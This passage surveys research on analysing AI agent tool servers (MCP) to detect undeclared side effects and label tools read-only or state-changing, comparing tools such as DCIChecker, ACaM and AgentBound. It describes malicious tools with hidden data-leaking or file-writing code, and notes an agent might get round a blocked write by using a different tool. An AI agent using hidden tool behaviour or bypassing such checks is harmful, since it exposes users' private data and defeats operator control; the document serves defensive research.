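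When a program passes a function around as a value, Cargo Scan takes the unusual approach of flagging the place where the program creates that value, and the reviewer checks the code there. This avoids false alarms from functions such as `map`, which applies whatever function it receives to each item of a list. If the analysis looked for effects at that call, it would have to treat `map` as capable of anything and flag every use of it. Flagging where function values are created also catches a harmful comparison function that a caller passes to a sorting package.

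Of the 10,000 most downloaded crates, 3,434 contain no effects by this strict standard, and about 3% of the crates contain about 85% of all effects. Zoghbi and colleagues analysed each crate without its dependencies, so a crate among the 3,434 may still call a dependency that writes files. Even so, the hard cases seem to be concentrated in a small part of the code.

The researchers also reviewed hyper, a widely used HTTP library, and its six default dependencies. On average, they couldn't judge 30.8% of a crate's effects without looking at the callers. Their example is a function that reads whatever file its caller names, which may be a settings file or a private key. Labeling this function read-only doesn't require knowing which file it reads, because reading either one changes nothing. Reviewers can often tell whether a function writes even when they can't tell whether it is safe.

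### Synopses for agent tools

Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, apply reachable effects to agent tools directly. Their prototype, from Brown University, analyses MCP servers written in Rust and uses the result to decide whether an agent may make a particular call. Their main example is a tool that, according to its description, writes text to a file. In simplified form, and in Python:

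```python
def write_file(path, content):
    metrics.send({"tool": "write_file", "size": len(content)})
    with open(path, "w") as f:
        f.write(content)
```

The description omits the first line of the body, which sends usage statistics to another machine. Someone who works on confidential code may find even that unacceptable.

The analysis depends on effect annotations on library functions. Adam and colleagues annotate fairly high-level functions because the operating system's `write` call is too general, since it can send data to a file, a network connection or another process. They recommend that an analyser either reject code that bypasses the annotated functions and makes system calls itself, or assign it a very broad effect. In the Rust version of `write_file`, the analysis finds `std::fs::write` and, deeper in the call chain that starts at the metrics line, `std::net::TcpStream::write`.

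From these it produces a synopsis, a short list of which inputs can influence which effects:

| Input | Effect |
|---|---|
| `path` | `fs:write` |
| `content` | `fs:write` |
| `content` | `net:write` |

The last row shows the metrics call, which sends only the length of the text off the machine. But that length depends on `content`, and the synopsis doesn't record how much of an input is sent.

A synopsis is closer to a read-only label than a Capslock report is, because a synopsis lists reading and writing files as separate effects. An operator could label a tool read-only if its synopsis contains no write. This works well for files but not for the network, because `net:write` means that the tool sends data, and a program has to send a request even to look up the weather. That definition is useful for detecting leaks, since a request can carry private data in its address, but a read-only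 test based on it would raise a false alarm for every lookup on a remote service. Marking an HTTP library's functions with different effects for `GET` and `POST` requests would remove many of these alarms, provided that the remote service doesn't change anything in response to a `GET`.

The server's developer runs the analysis, and the server sends the synopsis when a client connects. This could help with servers that a third party hosts, but the operator needs proof that the server is running the code the developer analysed. Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation for this, which uses special hardware to verify the program running on another machine.

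### The Paralegal engine

The prototype runs on *Paralegal* (Adam, Zech and colleagues, 2025), a Rust analyser built to find privacy bugs in web applications. Paralegal builds a program dependence graph. Each node is a value at one point in the program, and an edge means that one value can affect another, either directly or by deciding which branch runs. In `write_file`, a path leads from `content` to its length, then to the metrics message, then to the network write. The prototype follows such paths from a tool's entry point and collects the annotated functions it reaches.

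Paralegal analyzes each call to a function separately, so it doesn't mix up data from two tools that share a helper. Rust programmers also mostly write code in which the compiler can tell which method a call runs, so the call graph has few uncertain edges.

When library code is unavailable or too complex to analyse, Paralegal approximates what a function does from its type, which shows the arguments that the function may change. This works for changes to memory, but Rust's types don't record I/O, so a function that takes a file name and returns nothing may print the name or delete the file. To find an external effect in a library, the analysis needs either an annotation on the library function or the library's code, down to an annotated function.

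The graph is guaranteed to contain every real dependency only if the program uses no unsafe features, such as pointer arithmetic or calls to C. It may therefore miss dependencies in a Rust tool that stores its data in SQLite, a database library written in C.

### Three scenarios on one server

Adam and colleagues tested the prototype on an existing Rust server for programming assistants. They wrote three scenarios, each with an intended variant that the protection should allow and a harmful one that it should block:

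- **Settings file.** The user asks the agent to save an API key in the project's `.env` file and to add instructions to `.bashrc`, a file in the home directory that configures the shell. In the harmful variant, the model guesses the wrong directory and creates the `.env` file there.
- **Confidential code.** The user works on an open-source library and a proprietary application through the same server. In the harmful variant, the server contains the hidden metrics call, which the researchers had added.
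- **Publishing to GitHub.** The agent copies a `.env` file into a project and later publishes the project. In the harmful variant, the file contains a secret API key.

The researchers recorded sessions with two small Claude models and replayed them under four kinds of protection. For each tool call, a policy defined which effects were acceptable, such as file writes inside the project folder.

| Protection | Intended variants allowed | Harmful variants blocked |
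|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static effect detection | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Static effect detection with run-time checks | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Static detection alone blocked the intended variant of the settings-file scenario. The synopsis shows that the tool writes to a file, but the path is an argument supplied only at call time. The analysis couldn't rule out a write to the wrong place, so the client refused every write. Run-time checks solved this. The tool's developer replaces each plain write with one that checks the path against the policy and fails if the path isn't allowed. The static analysis then confirms that no effect bypasses these checks and that the tool's code can't change their settings.

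The synopsis correctly classifies `write_file` as state-changing, since the tool changes state whatever path it receives. The refusal in that scenario is therefore not an error in the analysis when the goal is a read-only label. The run-time checks control which writes go through, not whether the tool writes at all. They would matter for the label only with tools that read or write depending on their arguments, such as one that runs shell commands.

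The test is mainly a demonstration. It covers one server and six short sessions, and the researchers supplied the policies themselves. Static detection found the metrics call, but the researchers had planted it and knew that it led to an annotated function. They don't report how many of the server's tools the analysis classified correctly, so readers can't tell how often it raised false alarms or missed effects.

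Static analysis also contributed little to the success in the GitHub scenario, establishing only that a shell command might use the network. The researchers had told the agent what the `.env` file contained, and the policy engine disallowed all shell commands once the session included a secret key. Replaying recorded sessions makes the comparison fair because each protection faces the same calls, but it doesn't show what a model does after a refusal. A live agent might try to write the same file with a different tool.

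Using Rust probably improved the results as well. Adam and colleagues credit its strong types and strict encapsulation for the reliability of their analysis. They note that many tool servers use Python or JavaScript, where soundness is much harder to achieve, and they expect an analysis for those languages to be more conservative and reject more valid calls. The call-graph gaps in JavaScript support that expectation. Even in Rust, the analysis can't follow a call into a shell command, a database or a web service, so it has to assume the worst about what happens there.

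## Searching Python tool servers for sensitive calls

Adam and colleagues tested their analysis on one Rust server, but Python is a far more common language for tools. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) analysed 110,482 server repositories in seven languages and found that 43% were mainly in Python and less than 3% in Rust.

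Researchers have run much simpler analyses than Paralegal on thousands of Python servers. These analyses find the function behind each tool, follow a few calls from it, and look for names on a list of sensitive calls, such as `os.remove`. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, DCIChecker, which finds tools whose descriptions don't match their code. A static analysis collects each tool's code, and a language model then compares it with the description.

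### Finding the function behind a tool

An analysis has to work out from a server's registration code where each tool starts. DCIChecker recognises four patterns:

```python
@mcp.tool(description="Get the forecast for a city.")   # pattern 1
def get_forecast(city): ...

@mcp.tool()                                             # pattern 2
def get_forecast(city):
    """Get the forecast for a city."""

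Tool(name="forecast", description="...", callable=get_forecast)   # pattern 3

mcp.add_tool(get_forecast, description="...")           # pattern 4
```

Patterns 1 and 2 register a function with a decorator, a line above the function. In pattern 2, the description comes from the docstring, the text at the top of the function. All four patterns name the function where they register it, so the analysis can go straight to its code.

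Many servers don't do this. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, went through 100 Python projects and 100 JavaScript or TypeScript projects by hand:

| How the server connects tools to functions | Python | JavaScript or TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Declares each tool together with its function | 54 | 30 |
| Calls a separate registration method | 1 | 14 |
| Receives every tool call in one general handler | 13 | 44 |
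| Other or mixed styles | 32 | 12 |

A general handler receives the tool's name as an argument and then picks the function to run. In simplified form:

```python
@server.list_tools()
async def list_tools():
    return [Tool(name="list_notes"), Tool(name="delete_note")]

@server.call_tool()
async def call_tool(name, arguments):
    handler = getattr(notes, f"handle_{name}")
    return await handler(arguments)
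```

`getattr` looks up a method by a name computed at run time, so the server's source code never calls `handle_delete_note` by name. None of DCIChecker's four patterns fits this server. As in JavaScript, the computed name means that an analysis either misses the deletion or attributes it to both tools.

MCP-BiFlow, Hou and colleagues' analyser, collects the tool names that a server publishes and finds the function each name leads to. It handles 10 ways of publishing a tool and 16 ways of dispatching a call, including chains of `if` statements, tables that map names to functions, and computed names like the one above. It analyses each tool separately, starting from that tool's branch of the handler, so it doesn't attribute the deletion in `handle_delete_note` to `list_notes`.

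MCP-BiFlow looks for security holes, such as an argument that reaches a shell command, but its results show how much depends on finding the entry point. The researchers confirmed 424 of its findings in real servers. With entry-point recovery switched off, it found only 287 of them. Of 32 known vulnerabilities, CodeQL found one, the commercial analyser Snyk Code ten, and MCP-BiFlow 30. Part of that gap comes from MCP-BiFlow's other rules, which track how data enters and leaves a tool.

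Other researchers have widened the range of patterns further. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses CodeQL to recover tools that a server registers as web routes or lists only at run time. Tang and colleagues wrote 56 patterns for seven languages and extracted 1,328,233 tools, 553,615 of them in Python, but these counts don't show how many tools the patterns missed.

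An operator can check for tools the analysis missed by starting the server and requesting its tool list. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers this way. If the operator treats every missed tool as state-changing, missing one leads only to an unnecessary prompt. Finding a tool but overlooking part of the code behind it is more dangerous.

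### Three layers of code

From the tool's own function, DCIChecker follows calls to other functions in the same project. The forecast tool below is a variation on one of Shi, Zhang and colleagues' examples, a weather lookup that secretly keeps a history:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def get_forecast(city):
    """Get the forecast for a city."""
    remember(city)
    return fetch_forecast(city)

def fetch_forecast(city):
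    return requests.get("https://api.example.com/forecast",
                        params={"city": city}).json()

def remember(city):
    history.append(city)
    save_history()

def save_history():
    write_text("history.json", json.dumps(history))

def write_text(path, text):
    with open(path, "w") as f:
        f.write(text)
```

DCIChecker reads three layers of code, starting with the tool's own function. The second layer contains `fetch_forecast` and `remember`, and the third contains `save_history`. To reduce clutter, DCIChecker doesn't look inside common utilities such as `json.dumps`. It then searches the collected code for calls on its sensitive list and records their arguments, keeping constants and replacing computed values with placeholders.

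For this tool, the search finds only `requests.get`, along with the address it contacts. The call to `open` that writes the file is in the fourth layer, so the analysis never reads it. A language model might infer from the name `write_text` that the tool writes something, but the list of sensitive calls doesn't include the write.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues chose the limit of three layers after measuring how deep the calls go. Of 9,975 tools, 84.6% had no project code below the second layer. In the other 1,537, only 4.7% of the 35,780 third-layer calls led to more project functions. They estimate that three layers capture over 95% of the local code.

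That 4.7% is a share of calls, but judging the effect on labels requires knowing the share of tools affected. It amounts to 1,672 calls, more than one for each of the 1,537 tools, so the limit could cut off code in a few tools or in all of them, depending on how the calls are distributed. Another 43.3% of the calls in the third layer, about ten per tool, go to external libraries, and DCIChecker doesn't follow those at any depth.

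Some of the utilities DCIChecker skips can have side effects. Python's `pickle` module can run arbitrary code while loading data, `asyncio` can start a shell command, and `logging` can send email as well as write to a file. DCIChecker finds such a call only if its list of sensitive functions names the function separately. Two of the 118 vulnerable paths that Hou and colleagues confirmed in real servers end in `asyncio.create_subprocess_shell`.

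DCIChecker also requires the module's name in front of a sensitive function, as in `requests.get`. Searching for `get` alone would also match dictionary lookups, and the stricter rule removed 1,770 false matches. But if a program uses `from os import remove` and then deletes a file with `remove(path)`, the rule misses the deletion unless the analysis traces `remove` back to its import.

### The calls it found

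The search covered 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers and found 7,562 sensitive calls in 4,479 of the tools:

| Kind of call | Examples | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Network | `requests`, `httpx`, `socket` | 3,606 |
| Environment variables | `os.getenv` | 2,653 |
| Running programs or code | `subprocess.run`, `os.system`, `eval` | 709 |
| File system | `open`, `os.remove`, `shutil.rmtree` | 344 |
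| Cloud services and credentials | `boto3`, `keyring` | 164 |
| Threads and processes | `threading`, `multiprocessing` | 82 |
| Email | `smtplib.SMTP` | 4 |

More than a third of these calls only read an environment variable, and `open` can read a file as well as write one. A call to `os.remove` is good evidence that a tool is state-changing, although the tool may never run the branch that contains it. A call to `subprocess.run` doesn't show whether a tool changes state unless we know which program it starts.

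DCIChecker found no sensitive call in the other 14,721 tools (77% of the total), but that doesn't make them read-only. It would miss `get_messages`, the tool that marks a user's mail as seen, because that tool writes through `db.execute` and DCIChecker's list of sensitive calls has no category for databases. It would also miss a tool that posts to a chat channel with `slack.chat_postMessage`, because the network call is inside Slack's library, which DCIChecker doesn't analyze. In a Go program, Capslock would follow such a call into the library.

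The count of 344 file-system calls also looks too low. When Shi, Fu and colleagues sorted their 1,856 tools by description, they put 6.1% under file access and 7.1% under database access. At the same rates, about 1,170 of DCIChecker's 19,200 tools would work with files and 1,360 with databases. The comparison is rough because one sample contains popular servers and the other only Python ones. But 344 calls can account for at most 344 tools, so many file tools probably access files through functions that the search didn't match. The largest group in the popular sample, at 44.4%, operates various platforms, which Python programs often do through a vendor's library.

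An earlier scan has similar gaps. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, searched 2,562 MCP applications and found that 1,438 contained network calls, 1,237 contained calls that control processes or the system, and 613 contained file calls. Their scan also skips third-party code. It counts whole servers, so one deletion marks a server even if it also has thirty harmless lookups.

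An operator could make such a search more cautious by having it return "unknown" for any tool that calls a library without a model. There are about ten library calls per tool in the third layer alone, so very few of the deeper tools would get a label until someone wrote models for the most common libraries.

### What a network call reveals

Nearly half of the sensitive calls are network calls, and all of these would belong in that category:

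```python
requests.get("https://api.example.com/forecast")
requests.delete("https://api.example.com/notes/17")
requests.post("https://api.example.com/graphql", json={"query": text})
```

`requests.get` is probably a lookup, and `requests.delete` probably removes a note. The `requests.post` call uses GraphQL, a query language in which reads and writes commonly go to the same address by the same HTTP method. Whether the call changes anything depends on `text`, which the program may compute at run time. A Python program can also call `requests.request(method, url)`, where even the HTTP method is a variable.

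DCIChecker keeps a request's method and address when they are constants. Both help tell whether the call is read-only or state-changing, and someone who knows the remote service can often decide from them alone. However, the Python code doesn't show what the service does when it receives the request.

### Detecting undeclared state changes

Shi, Zhang and colleagues also compared several detectors on synthetic tools. They started with 280 real tools whose descriptions matched their code and split them into seven groups of 40. For each tool, a language model wrote three versions with a mismatch between description and code, and a person chose the best. One group contains undeclared state changes, such as a file search that also changes the folder's permissions, and another contains undeclared data leaks.

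| Detector | What it was made for | State changes found | Data leaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | general code security | 1 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| Bandit | security of Python code | 8 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| MCP-Shield | security of MCP servers | 1 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Agent Scan | security of agents and MCP servers | 12 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| MCPDiff | comparing descriptions with code | 26 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
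| DCIChecker | comparing descriptions with code | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The low scores for Semgrep and Bandit are unsurprising, because these scanners look for dangerous code and an ordinary file write doesn't count as dangerous. A clean report from either one therefore doesn't show that a tool only reads. The researchers had to rebuild MCPDiff from its published description, so the original might score differently. DCIChecker's score of 39 depends on the language model that reads the collected code, and the researchers didn't score the static search alone in this test.

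None of these figures measures the accuracy of a read-only label. If a tool's description says it deletes a note and the code does so, DCIChecker correctly finds no mismatch, but the tool is state-changing. DCIChecker also flagged a real tool that is described as giving a weather forecast but looks up exchange rates, a serious mismatch in a tool that may well be read-only. Undeclared side effects of any kind make up only 24.8% of the mismatches it reported in real servers. The most common mismatch, at 35.4%, is a description that overstates what the code does.

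The synthetic test is also easier than real code in one respect, because the language model wrote each mismatch into a description and code that the researchers had already collected. It therefore provides little evidence about writes inside a library or below the third layer.

### Recall in a balanced sample

For real tools, Shi, Zhang and colleagues report a recall of 97%, meaning that DCIChecker finds 97% of the tools with a mismatch. They measured this on 400 tools, of which DCIChecker had flagged 200 and passed 200. Human reviewers found that 8 of the flagged tools had no mismatch and that 5 of the passed tools did:

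recall in the sample = 192 / (192 + 5) = 97.5%

In the full set, DCIChecker passes far more tools than it flags. It could check 17,030 tools, since the rest had no description, and it flagged 1,907 of them and passed 15,123. Each passed tool in the sample therefore represents about 76 tools, while each flagged one represents fewer than ten. Scaling both halves up to their real size gives:

mismatches found = 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831

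mismatches missed = 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378

recall in the full set ≈ 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

This estimate is based on only five missed tools. A 95% confidence interval for the share of passed tools with a mismatch runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%, which puts recall between about 68% and 94%. The 96% precision doesn't need the same correction because it is calculated only from the flagged tools.

Read-only labels would raise the same problem. Suppose someone tested a classifier on 200 tools it had labelled read-only and 200 it had labelled state-changing. If the classifier had labelled most of the full set read-only, the sample would understate the share of state-changing tools that it mislabels as read-only.

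### Keywords and verbs

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a scanner that searches Python files and tool descriptions for keywords and text patterns but doesn't follow calls. A pattern such as `open(..., 'w')` indicates that the server can write files. mcp-sec-audit has separate categories for reading and writing files, but it reports on a whole server, so it can't distinguish `list_notes` from `delete_note` when both are in the same program. Like NodeShield's word search, it also produces false matches and misses indirect calls.

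The researchers tested mcp-sec-audit on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static search flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it doesn't yet support JavaScript. The test included no harmless servers, so it can't show how often the search raises false alarms.

mcp-sec-audit can also run a server in a sandbox, send it hostile inputs and record what it does to files, the network and other programs. This flagged all nine servers. However, five of the JavaScript servers received exactly the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws range from outdated packages to hidden instructions in retrieved text. The score may largely reflect what any of these servers does when it starts, so it wouldn't help much in deciding which tools write.

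Yao and colleagues needed a quick way to find destructive tools for their study of approval prompts. They wrote an extractor that flags a tool if any of these conditions holds:

- A word in its name is a destructive verb, such as `delete`, `send` or `deploy`, and the name doesn't begin with a reading verb, such as `get` or `list`.
- Its annotations mark it as destructive and not as read-only.
- Its description warns that the action is permanent or that nobody can undo it.
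- Its code asks for confirmation before acting.

The researchers checked what the extractor had missed by having two language models list every tool in 40 of the repositories, read the code and identify the destructive ones. The models found 1,519 tools, of which 319 were destructive. The extractor had flagged 54 of these and missed 265, or 83%. For 131 of the missed tools, it failed to find the entry point, often because the server registered its tools through a framework's wrapper or generated them from a table. It found the other 134, but none of its conditions applied to them.

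Even perfect rules would have missed the 41% of destructive tools that the extractor did not find, and the actual rules flagged only 29% of those it did find. The missed tools came from 17 of the 40 repositories, so these percentages could be quite different in another sample. Yao and colleagues used the extractor only to select tools for closer study, and they corrected their estimates for the tools it missed. An operator who used it to decide which calls can skip approval would have no such correction.

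The rules would probably do worse at finding state-changing tools in general. Many of these tools have milder verbs in their names, and a tool that saves a draft wouldn't need a warning that its action is permanent. The verb rule can't flag `get_messages`, because the name begins with `get`.

Many developers leave out annotations, so annotations don't fill the gap. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found that 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in a random sample from the official registry had none. Of the 194 servers in that sample that offered tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and the other 122 had none.

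## Static analysis combined with language models

DCIChecker, the system by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, misses library calls such as `slack.chat_postMessage`. Many programmers would recognise such calls at once, and so would a language model, which has probably seen the library's documentation in training.

Static analysis and language models tend to have different weaknesses. Static analysis can follow a call through ten functions as reliably as through two, but it needs a rule for the library function at the end. A language model can often supply that rule, but it tends to miss steps when it traces a long chain itself, and to accept a tool's description as true. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, compared language models with their own system, which combines both methods, at reconstructing the paths along which hidden code leaked a secret. The models usually identified the secret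 and its destination correctly, but they failed to give the full sequence of calls in between 40% of the time, compared with 7% for the combined system.

*Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier system, IRIS, that splits the work between a language model and CodeQL. The model labels library functions, and CodeQL then does the tracing.

### How ACaM divides the work

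ACaM, from Pennsylvania State University and IBM Research, works out what each tool of a Python agent can do. Take this tool:

```python
@tool
def find_order(number):
    """Look up an order."""
    note_lookup(number)
    return requests.get(SHOP_URL, params={"number": number}).json()

def note_lookup(number):
    history.put(number)
```

Suppose `history` comes from a separately installed company package, and `put` adds a row to a database. The tool is then state-changing, although its docstring describes a lookup.

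ACaM first divides the program into components. It recognises `@tool`, a marker from the LangChain framework, as the start of a tool, and assigns to that tool all the project code the tool can reach, directly or indirectly. Here the component consists of `find_order` and `note_lookup`. If another tool also called `note_lookup`, that helper would belong to both components.

ACaM next finds the conduits, its term for channels through which data enters or leaves a function, such as files, network calls, databases and global variables. Fixed rules cover standard patterns, including `requests.get`, but none covers `history.put`. ACaM therefore sends a language model the list of calls in the codebase and its own candidate rules. The model reviews the candidates and proposes rules for calls that they don't cover. In this case, it might propose that `history.put` writes to a database. ACaM makes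 this request once per codebase and then applies the rules mechanically. If the model proposes a rule for an invented function that the code never calls, the rule has no effect.

Static analysis then records the database write and the network call as facts about `find_order`. From such facts ACaM fills in a fixed list of 19 properties, four of which matter most for a read-only label:

| Property | Meaning | `find_order` |
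|---|---|---|
| `file_write` | writes local files | NO |
| `writes_persistent_store` | writes to a database, cache or message queue | YES |
| `external_communication` | makes outgoing network calls | YES |
| `subprocess_call` | starts other programs | NO |

Every property starts as UNKNOWN. Static analysis locks the values that follow directly from the facts, including both YES values here. The model then receives the locked values and the facts in a separate request for each component, and fills in the remaining values. It can answer YES, NO or UNKNOWN, or make the value depend on another component. It can't change a locked value, because ACaM rederives them after each request. As Santra and colleagues describe them, both requests contain facts extracted from the code rather than the tool's description, so the words "Look up an order" should not affect the result.

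A final stage tracks values as they pass between components. For example, if one tool stores a password in a shared dictionary and another sends that dictionary to a server, this stage finds the leak. It adds little when detecting file writes and similar effects, because each tool's component already includes its helpers.

ACaM's purpose is to find leaks and other security flaws, so it produces no read-only label, but an operator could compute one from the properties:

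state-changing = `file_write` OR `writes_persistent_store` OR `external_communication` OR `subprocess_call` OR `executes_dynamic_code`

The last property covers code that the program generates at runtime. A tool is state-changing if any answer is YES, read-only if all five are NO, and UNKNOWN otherwise. An operator who counts lasting server memory, such as the shopping baskets, as external state would add `writes_shared_state`.

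### How accurate the properties are

Santra and colleagues collected 43 agents from public GitHub repositories, with about six tools each, and determined the correct property values by hand for 24 test programs. Ten of these were agents from the collection, and the other 14 were copies of those ten with one or two hidden leaks added. The table shows macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each possible value of a property and then averages over the values:

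| System | 10 original agents | 14 altered copies | Average of both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACaM | 97.3% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| Static analysis alone | 94.4% | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| Language model alone | 81.0% | 81.8% | 81.4% |

The figures for the language model alone are best-case results, since they come from the best of 12 combinations of prompt and model for each agent. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and newer ones may do better.

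Static analysis alone comes within five points of the full system. Three of the 24 programs account for about 85% of the total improvement from adding the model. For the other 21, the model raised the score by less than one point on average. One altered copy went from 42.8% to 98.3%. Macro-F1 can jump like this because a value that occurs only once in a program counts as much as one that occurs fifty times. The model seems to help a lot in a few programs and hardly at all in the rest, though 24 programs with so much shared code are limited evidence for this.

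The paper gives scores for each agent but not for each property, so we don't know how accurate `file_write` is. Many of the 19 properties concern secrets or privileges and have no bearing on a read-only label. Across all 19, 99.2% of the values were correct. If errors were independent and equally likely for every value, about 4% of tools would have at least one wrong value among the five in the formula. The true share may be lower, because recognising a file write takes less judgment than deciding whether a branch checks the user's privileges.

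Between 0.5% and 2% of the values also changed from one run to the next. An operator could keep labels stable by storing the results and repeating the analysis only when the code changes. The analysis costs little, at 49 cents per agent for the fixed properties.

ACaM's scope is a bigger limitation. It analyses only Python and recognises tools from five agent frameworks, so a server that registers its tools through one of MCP's own libraries would need new registration rules. It doesn't cover native code, remote components, or code that defeats the analysis through reflection, obfuscation or construction at run time. Santra and colleagues assume an attacker who hides a dangerous function behind a harmless description, not one who writes code to evade the analysis. ACaM is supposed to mark what it can't resolve as UNKNOWN rather than safe. Legitimate servers also use reflection, for instance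 when a general handler selects a function with `getattr`, so many tools could be marked UNKNOWN.

### Lookups and orders over the network

ACaM has separate properties for reading and writing files, and for reading and writing databases. For the network it has only `external_communication`, which covers any outgoing connection except calls to the agent's own language model. By these definitions, four simple tools would get the following values:

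| Tool | `file_write` | `writes_persistent_store` | `external_communication` | `subprocess_call` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches a weather forecast | NO | NO | YES | NO |
| Places an order with an online shop | NO | NO | YES | NO |
| Saves a note in a local database | NO | YES | NO | NO |
| Runs `git log` | NO | NO | NO | YES |

The forecast and the order have identical values for these properties, so the properties can't distinguish a lookup from a purchase. Treating every YES as state-changing is safe, but triggers a prompt for each lookup on a remote service. The `net:write` effect in the Rust prototype has the same drawback.

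ACaM's underlying graph is more detailed than the property. It names a conduit after the request type and address, so a call that posts to `PREFS_URL` appears as `http_post:PREFS_URL`. An operator could use these names to treat `GET` requests as reads, which is usually but not always right.

Vendor libraries often hide the type of request, and a language model could help here more than it does in the current design. A model could probably classify `PaymentIntent.create` in Stripe's payment library as starting a payment and `PaymentIntent.retrieve` as only looking one up. ACaM could add a twentieth property, "changes data at a remote service", and use the model to assign it wherever static analysis is inconclusive. Santra and colleagues don't test anything like this, so its error rate would have to be measured before an operator relied on it.

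### Permission lists written by models alone

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) uses a language-model agent without a static analyser. The agent reads an MCP server's code and documentation, but not its dependencies, and picks the capabilities the server needs from a fixed vocabulary, giving a reason for each. The vocabulary separates reading, writing and deleting files, but has a single entry for outgoing network access. GPT-5 mini drafts five lists of capabilities, and GPT-5 merges them into one.

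The researchers generated lists for 296 popular servers. Of these lists, 83.1% include outgoing network access and 49.3% include writing files. Each list describes a whole server, so it doesn't show which tools write files.

To check the lists, Bühler and colleagues sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Seventeen developers accepted the list, four rejected it, four were still discussing it, and about 74% never replied. They report that 80.9% of the lists were correct without changes, but this counts only the 21 that were accepted or rejected. With so few, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 92%, even if the developers who answered are typical of the rest.

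No developer named a missing capability, but two of the researchers found several when they wrote lists by hand for 48 of the servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 entries, though many entries are easy to get right (few servers use Bluetooth, for example). Twenty of the 48 servers had at least one difference, and 23 of the 29 differences were capabilities that the models had missed. A developer who answers "It's accurate, thanks" may not have searched the code for omissions.

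Like NodeShield, AgentBound limits the damage from a missed capability by blocking everything not on the list. AgentBound does this by running each server in a container. The container can also restrict a server to certain web addresses, but this restriction doesn't distinguish a lookup from an order at the same address.

### Soundness when a model supplies the facts

A conventional analysis can only guarantee that a tool is read-only if the call graph contains every call and the library models list every write. People already had to trust the library models when researchers such as Sălcianu wrote them by hand. In ACaM, a language model writes some of them, and how much of the guarantee still holds depends on whether the language model can only add effects or can also remove them.

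If a language model's rules can only add to the effects that static analysis finds for a tool, the combined analysis catches everything that static analysis would have caught alone. A wrong rule can cause a false alarm but never a new missed effect. This is a good argument for adding a model to an analysis such as DCIChecker's static search. ACaM uses the same principle when it marks conduits as public, internal or secret, since the model can raise a mark but not lower it.

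An analysis that already treats every unmodelled library call as a possible write gains nothing when a language model identifies more writes. The language model can help only by declaring some of those calls harmless, and any of these declarations may be wrong. When the analysis classifies a tool as read-only because of such a declaration, the guarantee depends on the declaration being correct.

ACaM also gives the model some power to remove effects. In the request about library rules, the model may reject a candidate rule as a false positive. If it wrongly rejected the rule for a function that writes files, static analysis would record no write, so the ban on overriding static facts would not apply. A safer version for read-only labels would let the model add rules freely but send each proposed removal to a person.

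One wrong rule can affect every tool that calls the function. When Santra and colleagues searched all 43 agents for vulnerable paths, two agents produced 85% of the false positives, mostly because of a few overly broad conduit rules. Similarly, a rule that wrongly marked a function as having no side effects could cause the analysis to miss those effects in every tool that calls it. However, a single list of rules per codebase is much easier for a person to review than separate judgments about every tool.

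Language models also make mistakes about simple library functions. *DAInfer+* (Masoudian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) infers from documentation whether Java library methods read, write, insert or delete data in memory. It reports that a language model may describe `Stack.contains`, which only checks whether an item is present, as a write. The team's earlier two-stage prompt labelled it a deletion. For inferring how data moves through the methods, language models trained on code reached 94% precision but at most 75% recall. A simpler technique, which compares each description numerically with standard definitions of the four operations, had over 82% recall and 85% precision. In side-effect analysis, the mistake about `contains` would only cause an unnecessary request for user approval. Low recall would be more serious, because a missed write leaves a state-changing tool labelled read-only.

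### Checking what the model proposes

If the library's code is available, a separate program can check the model's answer. Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026), in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, do this for Go programs. Their summaries describe where a function's data can go rather than what it changes. One example, `ProcessReq(log, req)`, writes an incoming request to a log and returns an error if something goes wrong. The model proposes that data can flow from `req` to `log` and nowhere else. The checker lists the flows that this summary excludes and tries to prove each one impossible:

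1. Data from `log` or `req` can't reach the return value, because the function returns only constants.
2. Data from `log` could reach `req` only if some code wrote to the memory behind `req`. The pointer analysis isn't precise enough to rule this out for the function as a whole, so the checker works out what each called function must not do and checks those functions separately.
3. The function that does the logging never changes the memory behind `req`, which completes the proof.

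The model's proposed summaries don't have to be trustworthy, because the checker certifies only those it can prove. In a test on six programs, the model wrote 97 summaries, which covered 2,535 methods because some applied to every implementation of an interface. The checker proved them for 93% of the methods and failed for 5%. For the remaining 2%, the proof succeeded, but the code used features such as reflection that could invalidate it.

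The 93% is less impressive than it looks because over 2,000 methods got a summary that allows for everything flowing everywhere. Such a summary is always safe, much like labelling a function state-changing. These summaries were still precise enough to cause no extra false alarms in the data-flow tests, but a read-only label would need more specific ones. The proofs also depend on a complete call graph and correct ready-made models of Go's standard library, and someone has to rerun the checker whenever the program changes.

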